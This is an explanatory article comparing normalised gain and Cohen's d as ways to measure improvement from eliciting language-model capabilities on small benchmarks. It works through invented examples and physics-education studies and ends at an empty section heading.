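# Normalised gain and Cohen's d as measures of improvement from prompting and fine-tuning on small benchmarks

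## Measuring improvement between two test scores

Normalised gain and Cohen's d measure how much a group's average score improved between two tests. Both divide the later average minus the earlier average by another quantity. Normalised gain divides it by the largest gain possible, which is the maximum score minus the earlier average, while Cohen's d divides it by the standard deviation of the scores. Normalised gain comes from physics teaching and Cohen's d from psychology, and researchers who study physics classes have argued for years over which to use. The same question arises when a developer tests a language model before and after prompting or fine-tuning to measure how much difference the change made.

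### Benchmarks, baselines and elicitation

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the results. *Early Insights from Developing Question-Answer Evaluations for Frontier AI* (Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen) describes a common kind, in which evaluators ask a model hundreds of questions and a program scores the answers. Other benchmarks set longer tasks, such as repairing a broken data pipeline or reproducing a published experiment, and a script checks the finished work. In the simplest scheme, each task scores 1 for success and 0 for failure. The average of these scores is the pass rate, so a model that solves 10 of 40 tasks has a pass rate of 0.25, or 25%.

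The pass rate depends on both the model and how the evaluator uses it. Elicitation means getting a model to show more of what it can do. The AI Security Institute, the British government body that tests advanced AI, lists several techniques in *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*: prompting the model to break a task into steps, giving it access to a command line or the internet, generating several answers and keeping the best, and running the model in a scaffold, a program that leads it through repeated rounds of work and revision. Fine-tuning, a further and usually short round of training, can also elicit capabilities. In *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, training as few as 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model, of which a large one has billions) recovered up to half of a performance gap.

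The score before elicitation is the baseline. It corresponds to what teachers call a pretest.

Evaluators care about the difference between the two scores because a carelessly tested model can look safer, or less useful, than it is. Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Elicitation Game* that people have drawn hidden capabilities out of models in numerous cases, sometimes long after release. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, warns that elicitation can also overfit, when the evaluator tunes the method to the test and the score overstates what the model can do elsewhere.

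The network treats human uplift, the improvement in people's performance when an AI system helps them, as a separate subject. Measuring it requires human participants, whereas elicitation studies compare a model with itself.

An evaluator may need a single measure of improvement to compare two prompting methods that different teams tried on different benchmarks, or to judge how much higher a determined user could push a score. The AI Security Institute cites research showing that elicitation can improve performance about as much as a five- to twenty-fold increase in training compute. Most studies have only two pass rates and no such conversion. A rise from 5% to 15% and a rise from 85% to 95% are both ten points, but they may not be equally impressive. Normalised gain and Cohen's d try to make such rises comparable by dividing the gain by another quantity.

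### Why the tests are short and the first scores low

Tests of advanced abilities are often much shorter than the question sets that Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen describe. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, attribute this to the cost of realistic tasks with reliable, expert-made answers. They cite a set of 510 labelled contracts that cost an estimated $2 million. Their other examples include a set of 15 competition mathematics problems and MLE-Bench, which has 75 data-science competitions.

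Long tasks are expensive to write and run. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) kept 46 of 120 candidate tasks for *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench*, all of which a model carries out through a computer's command line. An average run took 89 minutes. With GPT-5.5, each task cost about $21, so running the whole benchmark once cost nearly $1,000. Repeating it to measure how much the score varies by chance would cost more.

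Fine-tuning shrinks the test set further, because tasks used for training cannot also test the model fairly. *Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) used 363 of its 403 usable tasks for training and held back 40 for testing.

First scores are low partly by design. Li and colleagues repeatedly ran one model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, on their tasks and adjusted the tasks until they were difficult but still solvable in principle. Of the 17 models they then tested, ten completed no task perfectly, and the average pass rate was 3.2%. It was only 6.4% even when 95% of the available credit counted as a pass. The International Network cautions that very easy and very hard benchmarks are little use for comparing models, as with the ten models that tied at zero here. But detecting a new ability requires a test that current models mostly fail, so that scores can rise when a model gains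 the ability.

Scores near zero can rise quickly. In the extended version, *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra solved 37 of 77 tasks at the 95% threshold. However, 24 of those 37 were among the 30 newly built reconstruction tasks, and it solved 13 of the other 47.

The two versions also show why a baseline must differ from the later test only in the elicitation. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 7 of the original 46 tasks in the first version and 14 of 47 (the same tasks plus one) in the second. Between versions, Li and colleagues doubled the time limit to three hours, but they also repaired faulty tasks and graders, so the two scores don't show how much the extra time helped.

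### Four ways to compare two pass rates, and a fifth

Benchmark A, an invented example, has 40 pass/fail tasks. A model solves 2 of them at baseline. After elicitation it solves 10, made up of 9 new tasks and 1 of the original 2.

The percentage-point gain is the later pass rate minus the baseline. Here it is 25% minus 5%, or 20 points, which means the model now solves 20 more tasks out of every hundred. The fold change is the later pass rate divided by the baseline, which gives 5, and it expresses growth relative to the starting point. The odds ratio is the later odds of success divided by the baseline odds, where the odds are successes divided by failures. The odds rose from 2/38 to 10/30, so the ratio is 6.3. This measure is for comparing changes in a way that treats successes and failures alike.

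Normalised gain, written g, is

g = (post − pre) / (1 − pre)

where "pre" is the baseline and "post" the later pass rate, both on a scale from 0 to 1. The denominator is the headroom, the distance from the baseline to a perfect score. On benchmark A, g is 0.20 divided by 0.95, or 0.21: the model has closed 21% of the distance to full marks. The purpose of the division is to put groups that began at different levels on a common footing. Richard Hake proposed it for that reason after a survey of 62 physics courses. McKagan, Sayre and Madsen (2016), in *Normalized gain*, note that some researchers calculate a separate g for each student and average the results, but Hake's own definition uses the class averages, as the formula above does.

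Cohen's d needs one more idea. The standard deviation of a set of scores is, roughly, the typical distance of an individual score from the average. If everyone in a class scores close to 50%, the standard deviation is small; if half the class scores 20% and half 80%, it is large. Cohen's d is

d = (post − pre) / pooled standard deviation

The pooled standard deviation combines the spreads of the earlier and later scores. When both tests have the same number of scores, it is the square root of the average of the two squared standard deviations. Nissen, Talbot and colleagues (2016), in *A comparison of normalized gain and Cohen's d*, explain that dividing the change by it gives a result that doesn't depend on a particular test's scale, so researchers can compare changes measured with different tests.

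*Beyond normalized gain* (Christman, Miller and Stewart, 2024) reports on 175 students in a traditionally taught mechanics course. Their average score on a test of Newton's laws rose from 23.6% at the start to 41.1% at the end. This gain of 17.5 points is 23% of the 76.4 points available, so g is 0.23. The standard deviations were 19 points before and 27 after, which pool to about 23, so d is about 0.75, meaning that the average score rose by about three quarters of a standard deviation.

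On a pass/fail benchmark, the standard deviation is calculated across tasks, each scored 0 or 1, so it depends only on the pass rate p and equals √(p(1 − p)). For benchmark A, it is 0.218 at baseline and 0.433 afterwards, and the pooled value is 0.343. Dividing the gain of 0.20 by 0.343 gives a d of 0.58.

### Two benchmarks in opposite orders

A second invented benchmark, B, also has 40 tasks. The model solves 20 at baseline and 25 after elicitation, with 8 newly solved and 3 no longer solved. The headroom is 0.50 and the pooled standard deviation is 0.492.

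| | Benchmark A | Benchmark B |
|---|---|---|
| Solved at baseline | 2 of 40 (5%) | 20 of 40 (50%) |
| Solved after elicitation | 10 of 40 (25%) | 25 of 40 (62.5%) |
| Newly solved / lost | 9 / 1 | 8 / 3 |
| Percentage-point gain | 20 | 12.5 |
| Fold change | 5.0 | 1.25 |
| Odds ratio | 6.3 | 1.7 |
| Normalised gain, g | 0.21 | 0.25 |
| Cohen's d | 0.58 | 0.25 |

Elicitation worked slightly better on B when measured by normalised gain, but more than twice as well on A as on B when measured by Cohen's d. The arithmetic is correct in both columns, and the measures disagree because a baseline near zero affects their denominators differently. Someone using these figures to choose between two elicitation methods would choose differently depending on which measure they read.

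### Spread is different from uncertainty

The table gives no measure of uncertainty for any of its numbers. Chandrahas (2026), in *evalci*, complains that the dominant practice in language model testing is to report one accuracy figure per model and declare the higher one better, without asking whether chance could explain the gap. That question matters with 40 tasks, because each task is worth 2.5 points.

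The standard error estimates the standard deviation of the pass rates that would result from drawing many different sets of 40 tasks from the same large supply. In the simplest case, it equals the standard deviation of the individual scores divided by the square root of the number of scores. For B's baseline, that is 0.50 divided by the square root of 40, or about 0.08. Quadrupling the number of tasks would halve the standard error but leave the standard deviation of the individual scores about the same.

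Even people who know the subject well confuse the standard deviation with the standard error. *Best Practices for Administering Concept Inventories* (Madsen, McKagan and Sayre, 2014) recommends effect size, the family of measures that includes d, partly on the ground that the standard deviation "includes how many students you have", but that describes the standard error. A d of 0.58 indicates the same size of improvement whether it comes from 40 tasks or 4,000, although the result from 4,000 deserves much more confidence.

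A 95% interval expresses the uncertainty as a range. If the test were repeated many times, 95% of the intervals calculated this way should contain the true value. The textbook method extends 1.96 standard errors to each side of the estimate, which gives a range of about 35% to 65% for B's baseline. For A's baseline, the same method gives a lower limit below zero, which is impossible for a pass rate. Bowyer and colleagues recommend other methods for tests this small.

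The counts of newly solved and lost tasks also matter, because the two totals alone don't show that B's net gain of five tasks came from solving eight new ones and losing three. Both scores come from the same 40 tasks, so the data are paired. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) recommends comparing such results question by question because this can reduce the noise without requiring more data.

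### Three positions on what to report

Physics education researchers disagree about whether to use g or d. Nissen and colleagues compared the two on scores from 4,551 students in 89 science and mathematics courses, concluded that g favours groups with high pretest scores, and recommended d. Coletta and Steinert (2020), in *Why normalized gain should continue to be used*, rejected the claim that g is biased and defended its use, provided that comparisons also take account of students' reasoning ability or admissions-test scores. Christman and colleagues found that neither measure removed the differences between semesters in their own course, where incoming students' preparation varied. They proposed reporting how the later score depends on the earlier one, as a curve or an equation, so that readers can work out what a class with a different starting level would probably have achieved. Burkholder,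 Walsh and Holmes (2020), in *Examination of quantitative methods for analyzing data from concept inventories*, argued that the choice should depend on the research question, since each method can answer only some questions about learning.

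## The case for normalised gain

### Hake's survey of physics courses

Most of the evidence for normalised gain comes from physics classrooms. Hake (1998), in *Interactive-engagement vs traditional methods*, collected results from 62 introductory mechanics courses with 6,542 students. At the start and end of the course, each class took a multiple-choice test of Newtonian mechanics, either the Force Concept Inventory or the earlier and very similar Mechanics Diagnostic. Beginners can follow the questions without having studied physics, which makes a pretest worthwhile.

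Hake wanted to know whether "interactive engagement" taught physics concepts better than traditional courses. In the interactive courses, students worked through problems and experiments and got immediate feedback from classmates or teachers. The traditional courses relied on lectures, recipe-style laboratory work and exams that students could pass by following set procedures. Class averages on the pretest ranged from 18% to 71%, so comparing final scores would have favoured the classes that already knew some physics.

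In the survey data, classes with higher pretest scores tended to have higher final scores (correlation +0.55) but smaller percentage-point gains (−0.49). Pretest score had almost no correlation with g (+0.02). Hake concluded that g allowed a consistent comparison of classes with very different starting levels.

The 14 traditional courses had an average g of 0.23, with a standard deviation of 0.04 between courses. The 48 interactive courses averaged 0.48, with a standard deviation of 0.14. Hake defined a g below 0.3 as low, one between 0.3 and 0.7 as medium, and one above 0.7 as high, but didn't derive these cut-offs from any theory of learning. All the traditional courses and seven of the interactive ones were in the low band. The other 41 interactive courses were in the medium band, and no course reached the high one.

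Teachers volunteered their results, and Hake acknowledged that this favours outstanding courses. He also made six comparisons within single institutions, which are less open to that objection. In all six, the interactive courses had a higher normalised gain than the traditional ones, by between 0.23 and 0.33. At Harvard, interactive courses averaged 0.56 and a traditional one scored 0.27; at Ohio State, the figures were 0.42 and 0.18.

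The correlation of +0.02 pools the two kinds of course, so it can't show that starting level made no difference within each kind. Interactive courses averaged 0.55 in high schools and 0.45 in universities, although university classes generally started higher. Hake attributed the lower university figure to six courses that had trouble putting the methods into practice, which may be right. Without them, the figure was 0.53. Later results conflict. McKagan and colleagues cite one study that found a positive correlation between g and pretest scores, which is the basis for the criticism that g favours high starters. They also cite a review of published results that found no such correlation.

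In a 2003 post to a mailing list, Hake listed two independent definitions of the formula earlier than his own, by Hovland and colleagues in 1949 and by Frank Gery in 1972. Gery called it a "gap-closing" measure, which describes the arithmetic well.

### A model in which g is the right measure

A low correlation in one survey doesn't explain why dividing by the headroom should work. Navarrete-Ulloa, Giaconi and Contador (2026), in *Normal gains*, use a simple model of learning that supplies a reason. Let X be a student's score before the course and Y the score after it, both between 0 and 1. Then

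Y = X + (1 − X)F

The term (1 − X) is the part of the test that the student hasn't yet mastered, and F is the share of it that the student learns. Navarrete-Ulloa and colleagues call F the learning rate, but they warn that it is a proportion and has nothing to do with speed. Solving the equation for F gives (Y − X)/(1 − X), which is the formula for g.

The model's main assumption is that F is independent of X, so a student's starting score is no help in predicting what share of the rest the student will learn. This allows g to be calculated from class averages. When two quantities are independent, the average of their product equals the product of their averages. Taking averages on both sides of the equation therefore gives

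average Y = average X + (1 − average X) × average F

and solving for the average of F gives Hake's g. Without independence, the last term no longer splits into two averages, and g can differ from the average learning rate.

The model also fits the pattern in Hake's survey. Suppose two classes each learn half of what they don't know. The class that starts at 20% gains 40 points and finishes at 60%, while the class that starts at 60% gains 20 points and finishes at 80%. The better-prepared class gains less but finishes higher, and both have a g of 0.5.

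Navarrete-Ulloa and colleagues also note that F depends on the test and the population as well as on the learner, so a learning rate measured on one test may not hold on another. Similarly, two elicitation methods that each have a g of 0.25 on different benchmarks may not be equally good.

### A fixed share of failures

If the model holds for elicitation, a method repairs the same share of failures whatever the baseline. A method that repairs a fifth of failures would raise the pass rate from 5% to 24%, from 50% to 60%, or from 90% to 92%.

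This could happen if a fifth of failures at every baseline had the same cause. For example, a model might solve the problem but submit the answer in the wrong format, which a better prompt would fix. It is less likely if the causes change with the baseline. A weak model may fail mostly on tasks far beyond it, whereas a strong one may fail through slips that a second attempt would correct. The method would then fix a larger share of the strong model's failures.

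An experiment could settle the matter for language models, though Hake's survey can't. An evaluator would apply the same elicitation method to several models with different baselines on one benchmark, then plot each model's gain in pass rate against its baseline. If the method repairs a fixed share of failures, the points should lie near a straight line that slopes down to zero at a baseline of 100%. The shape would differ under other assumptions. The table shows how a method that raises a pass rate from 5% to 25%, as on benchmark A, would perform at other baselines if each of the four measures in turn stayed constant.

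| Baseline | Same g | Same percentage-point gain | Same odds ratio | Same fold change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 23% | 22.5% | 14% | 12.5% |
| 10% | 29% | 30% | 41% | 50% |
| 30% | 45% | 50% | 73% | impossible |
| 60% | 68% | 80% | 90% | impossible |

A constant g and a constant percentage-point gain lead to very different pass rates at a baseline of 60%, but to almost the same pass rates at baselines of 2.5% and 10%, where 40 tasks would be too few to tell them apart. An experiment using only very hard benchmarks would therefore provide little evidence about whether dividing by the headroom is right. Testing this would require some baselines in the middle of the scale.

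### Why guessing cancels out

The strongest mathematical argument for g concerns guessing. Suppose that a model can really solve a share p of the questions on a multiple-choice test and guesses the rest, with a probability c of being right each time. With four options, c is 0.25. Its expected score is

p + c(1 − p)

and the distance from that score to full marks is (1 − c)(1 − p). Guessing has shrunk the distance by a factor of (1 − c). The gain shrinks by the same factor, because both scores are compressed into the range between c and 1:

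observed gain = (1 − c)(post − pre)

observed headroom = (1 − c)(1 − pre)

The factor cancels when the first is divided by the second, so g is the same with or without guessing.

None of the other measures has this property. If benchmark A's 40 tasks became four-option questions and the model guessed whenever it didn't know the answer, its expected scores would be 28.75% and 43.75%.

| | Benchmark A, no guessing | With a 25% chance of guessing right |
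|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 5% | 28.75% |
| After elicitation | 25% | 43.75% |
| Percentage-point gain | 20 | 15 |
| Fold change | 5.0 | 1.5 |
| Odds ratio | 6.3 | 1.9 |
| Cohen's d | 0.58 | 0.32 |
| Normalised gain, g | 0.21 | 0.21 |

Fold change falls the most, because guessing adds a large amount to a baseline that was close to zero. Cohen's d falls because the gain is smaller and because the pooled standard deviation rises from 0.34 to 0.47 as the scores move towards the middle of the scale.

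*Correcting the Normalized Gain for Guessing* (Stewart and Stewart, 2010) tested the idea on physics students at the University of Arkansas. For each question, students had to choose between "I'm sure", which earned a full point for a correct answer but lost a quarter of a point for a wrong one, and "I'm guessing", which earned half a point with no penalty. Stewart and Stewart then marked the tests twice, first giving credit for every correct answer and then giving none for the guesses. Among 205 students who took a test on electricity and magnetism, removing the guesses cut the average pretest score from 30% to 9% and the final score from 66% to 57%, but the normalised gain was 0.52 both times.

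Stewart and Stewart's second test, the Force Concept Inventory, supports the claim less firmly. They report that the correction changed g only from 0.57 to 0.58 among 316 students, but their class averages give a change from 0.52 to 0.56. The published figures are presumably averages of the students' individual gains. By either calculation, g changed much less than the pretest score, which fell from 45% to 30%.

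The proof requires c to be the same before and after elicitation, but prompting can change how often a model guesses. For example, a model with no knowledge of the answers scores zero if it does not respond. If a new prompt makes it pick one of four options at random, its score rises to 25% and g is 0.25, with no change in its knowledge.

### Lucky passes and lost tasks

Guessing also affects how to interpret tasks that a model passes at baseline but later fails. On benchmark B, the model later passed eight of the 20 tasks it had failed at baseline, or 40%, but g is 0.25 because it subtracts the three tasks that the model newly failed.

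Smith and White (2021) show in *On Guessing* when the lower figure is the better one. They divide answers into those that changed from wrong to right, those that changed from right to wrong, and those that stayed the same. They assume that students forget nothing, so any answer that changed from right to wrong must first have been a lucky guess. Under that assumption, g equals the share of unknown material that the students learned, after correction for guessing.

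For example, on benchmark B the model failed 15 tasks after elicitation, three of which it had passed at baseline. If those three passes were luck, the chance of a lucky pass is 3 in 15, or 20%. The 20 baseline passes then consist of 15 tasks that the model could really do and five lucky passes. Including those five, there were 25 tasks that it couldn't really do. To produce the later results, elicitation must have taught it an average of 6.25 of those 25, or 25%, which is the value of g. Of the eight newly solved tasks, five reflect real improvement and three are new lucky passes.

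The interpretation of g changes if elicitation really made the model worse at some tasks. A longer prompt might help with eight tasks and confuse the model on three others. The method would then have fixed 40% of the failures and broken 15% of the successes, but g merges the two effects into one number. McKagan and colleagues cite research that found losses to be fairly common among physics students but couldn't determine whether they were real. Evaluators can check by running the model on the lost tasks again, which teachers can't easily do with a class.

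### Averaging the scores or averaging the gains

Hake calculated g from class averages, which gives the "gain of averages". The "average of gains" is the mean of the students' individual g values. With a language model, tasks can take the place of students if the evaluator runs the model on each task several times. Here are four invented tasks, each with five attempts before elicitation and five after.

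| Task | Baseline | After elicitation | Task's own g |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 2 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 | −1.00 |
| All four | 6 of 20 | 10 of 20 | |

The total pass rate rose from 30% to 50%, so the gain of averages is 0.20 divided by 0.70, or 0.29. The average of gains is only 0.07, because one fewer success on task 4 almost cancelled the improvement on the other three tasks.

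The two results differ because they weight the tasks differently. The gain of averages is an average of the tasks' gains, weighted by each task's headroom. There were 14 failed attempts at baseline, five each on tasks 1 and 2, three on task 3 and one on task 4, so task 4 has a weight of 1/14, compared with 1/4 in the average of gains.

Bao (2006), in *Theoretical comparisons of average normalized gain calculations*, showed how the difference between the average of gains and the gain of averages depends on which students improve. If all students gain the same number of points, those who started high have the largest individual gains, and the average of gains is higher than the gain of averages. If students who started low overtake those who started high, the average of gains is lower. Bao simulated classes of 100 students whose average score rose from 39% to 59%. The gain of averages was always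 0.33. The average of gains was about 0.36 when everyone improved equally, and between 0.26 and 0.29 when low and high starters changed places. In a real class of 105 students at Ohio State, the gain of averages was 0.435 and the average of gains was 0.364. Bao pointed to a number of students in that class with middling or high pretest scores whose scores had stayed the same or fallen.

Hake and Bao both thought that the choice between the gain of averages and the average of gains seldom matters in large classes. A benchmark of a few dozen tasks is more like a small class, so the choice may matter there. McKagan and colleagues report that most physics education studies don't specify which method was used, and that some authors print the equation for the gain of averages but calculate the average of gains.

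### Perfect baselines and normalised change

An individual g can also be undefined. Suppose a fifth task is added to the four above, with five successes in five attempts at baseline and four afterwards. Its headroom is zero, so its g would be −0.2 divided by 0. The gain of averages is still defined, because the totals are 11 of 25 at baseline and 14 of 25 afterwards, which give a g of 0.21. It becomes undefined only if the model passes every attempt at every task at baseline.

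When a student's baseline score is just below perfect, g is defined but can be very negative. Mosca, a physicist at the US Naval Academy, raised this problem on a teachers' mailing list in 1999 with the example of a student whose score fell from 29 out of 30 to 26, which gives a g of −3. Because g cannot exceed +1, it would take three students with perfect final scores to cancel this one out.

To remedy this, Marx and Cummings (2007) proposed in *Normalized Change* that a loss be divided by the largest possible loss, which is the first score. They still divide a gain by the largest possible gain. Mosca's student lost 3 of a possible 29 points, so the normalised change is −0.10. All values lie between −1 and +1. Marx and Cummings leave out students who score zero on both tests or full marks on both.

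Normalised change works well for a student who answers 30 questions, but it can be very misleading for a task attempted once. Such a task can only score 0 or 1. Its normalised change is +1 if it goes from fail to pass and −1 if it goes from pass to fail, and Marx and Cummings's rule excludes it if the result stays the same. On benchmark A, that leaves 10 of the 40 tasks, nine with +1 and one with −1, for an average of 0.80. Bao instead counts two perfect scores as 1 and two zeros as 0, which gives a different result.

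| Calculation | Benchmark A | Benchmark B |
|---|---|---|
| g from the total pass rates | 0.21 | 0.25 |
| Share of baseline failures that became passes | 0.24 | 0.40 |
| Average normalised change, unchanged tasks left out | 0.80 | 0.45 |
| Average normalised change, unchanged tasks counted as Bao does | 0.23 | 0.55 |

A reader who saw only a normalised gain of 0.80 would think that elicitation had made the model nearly perfect, even though it still fails 30 of 40 tasks.

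Applying normalised change to the total pass rates avoids this, but it weights losses far more heavily than gains when the baseline is near zero. On benchmark A, where the model starts with 2 successes and 38 failures, one more success gives a normalised change of +0.03 and one fewer gives −0.50.

### What measurement error does to the average of gains

Bao read the gap between the two calculations as information about which students had improved. Navarrete-Ulloa and colleagues offer random error in the test scores as another explanation. They prove that such error biases the average of gains downward, even when the learning-rate model is exactly true. The gain of averages is also biased in small groups, but this bias disappears as the group grows.

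Overstating the baseline lowers g by more than understating it by the same amount raises g, because overstating it shrinks the headroom, which is the denominator of g. Suppose a task's true pass rate rises from 60% to 80%, for a true g of 0.5. The evaluator measures the later rate correctly but is equally likely to measure the baseline as 50% or 70%. A baseline of 50% gives a g of 0.30/0.50, or 0.60, and a baseline of 70% gives 0.10/0.30, or 0.33. The baseline errors average to zero, but the two values of g average 0.47.

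The example also contains a false correlation, because the higher measured baseline goes with the lower g even though the true baseline was the same both times. Navarrete-Ulloa and colleagues prove that measurement error always has this effect in their model, so a negative correlation between pretest scores and individual gains isn't enough to show that those who started lower learned more. They recommend calculating both versions of g, treating a large gap between them as a warning, and reporting how reliable the test is.

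Repeated attempts at a benchmark task are a very unreliable test in this sense. With five attempts at a task whose true pass rate is 50%, the measured rate has a standard error of 22 percentage points. The proof also requires every measured baseline to be below 100%, but a model will pass all five attempts at a task with a true pass rate of 80% about a third of the time. Evaluators who want a single g for a benchmark should therefore calculate it from the total pass rates. To find out whether easy and hard tasks improved by different shares, they can also sort the tasks with one set of baseline runs and calculate the gains from another, so that luck in the first set doesn't bias the gains.

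Error also affects individual gains in current teaching research. *Enhancing learning gains through gamification and collaborative learning strategies* (2026), a study of biochemistry teaching, used a questionnaire with 40 true/false items and took a g of at least 0.3 to indicate meaningful learning. The paper acknowledges that students had a 50% chance of guessing each answer correctly. Guessing doesn't bias a g calculated from class averages, but the study calculated g for each student. A student who guessed every answer on both tests would have about a 6% chance of reaching 0.3.

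### When full marks are out of reach

Normalised gain is unaffected by an unknown chance level, but it depends heavily on the maximum score, because the formula assumes that a perfect score is attainable. Learning Subwiki's *Normalized gain score* advises setting the maximum at the score that experts can reliably reach. A benchmark's nominal maximum may be higher than that, because some tasks may have faulty instructions or graders that reject correct work. Li and colleagues had to fix both kinds of fault between the two versions of *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench*.

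Suppose that only 60% of benchmark A, or 24 of its 40 tasks, can be solved at all. The headroom is then 0.60 minus 0.05, and g is

0.20 / 0.55 = 0.36

instead of 0.21. The model's results haven't changed, but elicitation has now closed more than a third of the distance to the best possible score. By Hake's cut-offs, the gain has moved from low to medium.

A much smaller fault would change the comparison with benchmark B, where g is 0.25. If all of B's tasks can be solved but six of A's are impossible, the two benchmarks tie at 0.25, and if seven are impossible, A is ahead. An evaluator who hasn't checked all 40 tasks has little basis for saying which benchmark has the larger g.

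Using the wrong maximum can also make the learning-rate model appear to fail. Suppose a method fixes half of all fixable failures on a benchmark where the true maximum is 60%. A model that starts at 5% gains 27.5 points, and one that starts at 50% gains 5. If g is calculated with a maximum of 100%, the values are 0.29 and 0.10, so the method seems to work much better for the weaker model. With the true maximum of 60%, both values are 0.5.

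The error does not change the order of two methods compared on the same benchmark from the same baseline. Both gains have the same denominator, so correcting the maximum multiplies both g values by the same factor. In this case, however, percentage-point gains give the same order without any assumption about the maximum.

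## The case for Cohen's d

Cohen's d can be used even when full marks are unreachable, because its formula doesn't include the maximum score. Suppose a class's average on a 30-question test rises from 30% to 50%, and the standard deviation between students is 20 points both times. Then d is 20/20, or 1.0, and normalised gain (g) is 20/70, or 0.29. If the test had another 30 questions that nobody could answer, every student's percentage would halve. The averages would be 15% and 25%, and the standard deviation would be 10 points. The students would have learned just as much, and d would still be 1.0, but g would fall to 10/85, or 0.12.

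### Comparing results from different tests

Cohen's d is the same on any two tests whose scores convert into each other by multiplying by one fixed number and adding another, as Celsius converts into Fahrenheit. The added number cancels out of the gain, and the multiplier cancels out when the gain is divided by the standard deviation. Normalised gain, g, stays the same only if the conversion also turns full marks on one test into full marks on the other. Guessing adds luck to each student's score, so it isn't a conversion of this kind, and it lowers d.

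Nissen and colleagues want a measure with this property because science teachers use many different tests. Some tests measure what students learn in a semester and others what they learn over several years, so a teacher who gave both kinds in one course would get very different gains in percentage points. Cohen's d puts these gains in a common unit, so researchers can pool results from studies that used different tests.

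Cohen's d is also the usual measure of change in psychology, sociology and most education research, whereas g is rare outside the teaching of physics and neighbouring sciences. McKagan and colleagues observe that physics education researchers use g where researchers in other fields use effect size. The wider use of d is a good reason to report it to readers in those fields, but has no bearing on which measure describes learning better. Physics teachers who want to compare their classes with earlier ones have reason to report g instead, since decades of published results use it.

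McKagan and colleagues add that d is steadier than g in small classes, which is doubtful. Both measures have the same gain in the numerator, and neither formula includes class size. The standard deviation in d is itself an estimate, and a poor one when the class is small. Nissen and colleagues note that d exaggerates effects in small samples, though only by about 4% for two groups of ten and 1% for two groups of 40. This bias matters far less than chance variation in the gain.

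### Small, medium and large

In *A Power Primer* (1992), the psychologist Jacob Cohen calls a d of 0.20 small, 0.50 medium and 0.80 large. Researchers still use these labels, which he meant for planning experiments. To decide how many people to recruit, a researcher has to guess how large the effect will be. At the usual 5% significance level, an experiment needs 26 people in each of two groups for an 80% chance of detecting a large difference, 64 for a medium one and 393 for a small one.

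Cohen intended a medium effect to be one that a careful observer could see with the naked eye. On an IQ test with a standard deviation of 15, that is a difference of 7.5 points. A small effect was to be noticeably smaller than medium but not trivial, and a large effect was to be as far above medium as small was below it. Cohen admitted that the definitions "were made subjectively", regarded them as relative to the field of study, and recommended them only to researchers with no better basis for estimating an effect. In *The Meaningfulness of Effect Sizes in Psychological Research*, Schäfer and Schwarz (2019) dispute both of the usual ways to judge an effect in psychology, Cohen's labels and comparison with past results, citing differences between branches of the subject and possible biases in the research.

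The labels are especially unreliable for a gain between two tests. In the traditional mechanics course that Christman and colleagues reported, g was 0.23, which is low by Hake's cut-offs, but their figures give a d of about 0.75, which is almost large by Cohen's. Cohen's cut-offs refer to the difference between two separate groups, such as treated and untreated patients. A gain over a semester includes everything the students learned in that time, including much that any teacher might have taught them, so a high d is easier to reach. For the same reason, "medium" is a poor description of the d of 0.58 on benchmark A. It would be better to compare that d with gains from other elicitation methods on similar tasks.

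### Scores from 89 courses

The evidence that d is fairer than g comes mainly from Nissen and colleagues. They used scores from nine standard tests in physics, chemistry, biology and mathematics, which university teachers gave their classes at the start and end of a course through an online platform. They discarded tests that students had finished in under five minutes or left more than a fifth unanswered, final scores that had dropped implausibly far, and courses with more than 60% of their data missing. This left 4,551 students in 89 courses at 17 institutions. About 42% of these students lacked one of the two scores, so the researchers filled in the missing scores with plausible values 42 times and combined the results.

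Across the courses, g and d had a correlation of 0.75, while three ways of calculating normalised gain had correlations of at least 0.93 with one another. The measures g and d also differed in how they related to the underlying scores.

| Course statistic | Correlation with g | Correlation with d |
|---|---|---|
| Pretest average | +0.43 | −0.11 |
| Pretest standard deviation | +0.44 | −0.18 |
| Final average | +0.87 | +0.43 |
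| Percentage-point gain | +0.93 | +0.87 |

Nissen and colleagues based their case against g on the correlations with pretest scores and supported it with a regression. In the regression, d alone accounted for 55% of the variation in g between courses. Adding the pretest average raised this to 82%, and then adding the pretest standard deviation raised it to 92%. Pretest scores therefore explained most of the disagreement between the two measures.

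The regression is weaker evidence than it looks, because the two formulas have the same numerator. Dividing one by the other gives

g = d × (pooled standard deviation / headroom)

If two courses have the same d and the same spread, the one with the higher pretest average must have the higher g, because it has less room to improve. In a regression on almost any varied set of courses, pretest averages would therefore help explain the difference between g and d, even if g were the fairer measure.

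The correlations with pretest scores are better evidence because arithmetic alone didn't determine them. If well-prepared classes had gained fewer points, as they did in Hake's survey, g might have had no correlation with the pretest. In these 89 courses, the correlation between pretest average and percentage-point gain was +0.11, compared with −0.49 in Hake's data. Classes gained about as many points wherever they started, so those with higher pretest averages had a larger g because their gains were divided by a smaller headroom. These results don't fit well with the assumption that classes learn a fixed share of what they don't know.

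But the percentage-point gain was just as weakly correlated with the pretest as d was, so this evidence is no reason to divide the gain by the standard deviation. The case for dividing has to rest on the need to compare gains across different tests.

With 89 courses, a measured correlation of −0.11 is consistent with a true correlation between about −0.3 and +0.1. The courses also used nine different tests between them, so a low pretest average could mean either that the students were poorly prepared or that the test was hard.

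Donnelly, Mailloux-Huberdeau and colleagues (2017), in *Comparison of normalized gain and Cohen's d for Force Concept Inventory results*, avoided mixing tests by studying 1,626 students who took the same test in one introductory mechanics course at Texas State University. They started from two conflicting earlier findings. One study had found that g rose with both the average and the spread of pretest scores while d did not, and another had found no connection between g and the pretest average. The team, which included Nissen, compared the two measures on gaps between men and women and between racial and ethnic groups, where the choice of measure could change a conclusion about fairness.

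### Gains for men and women

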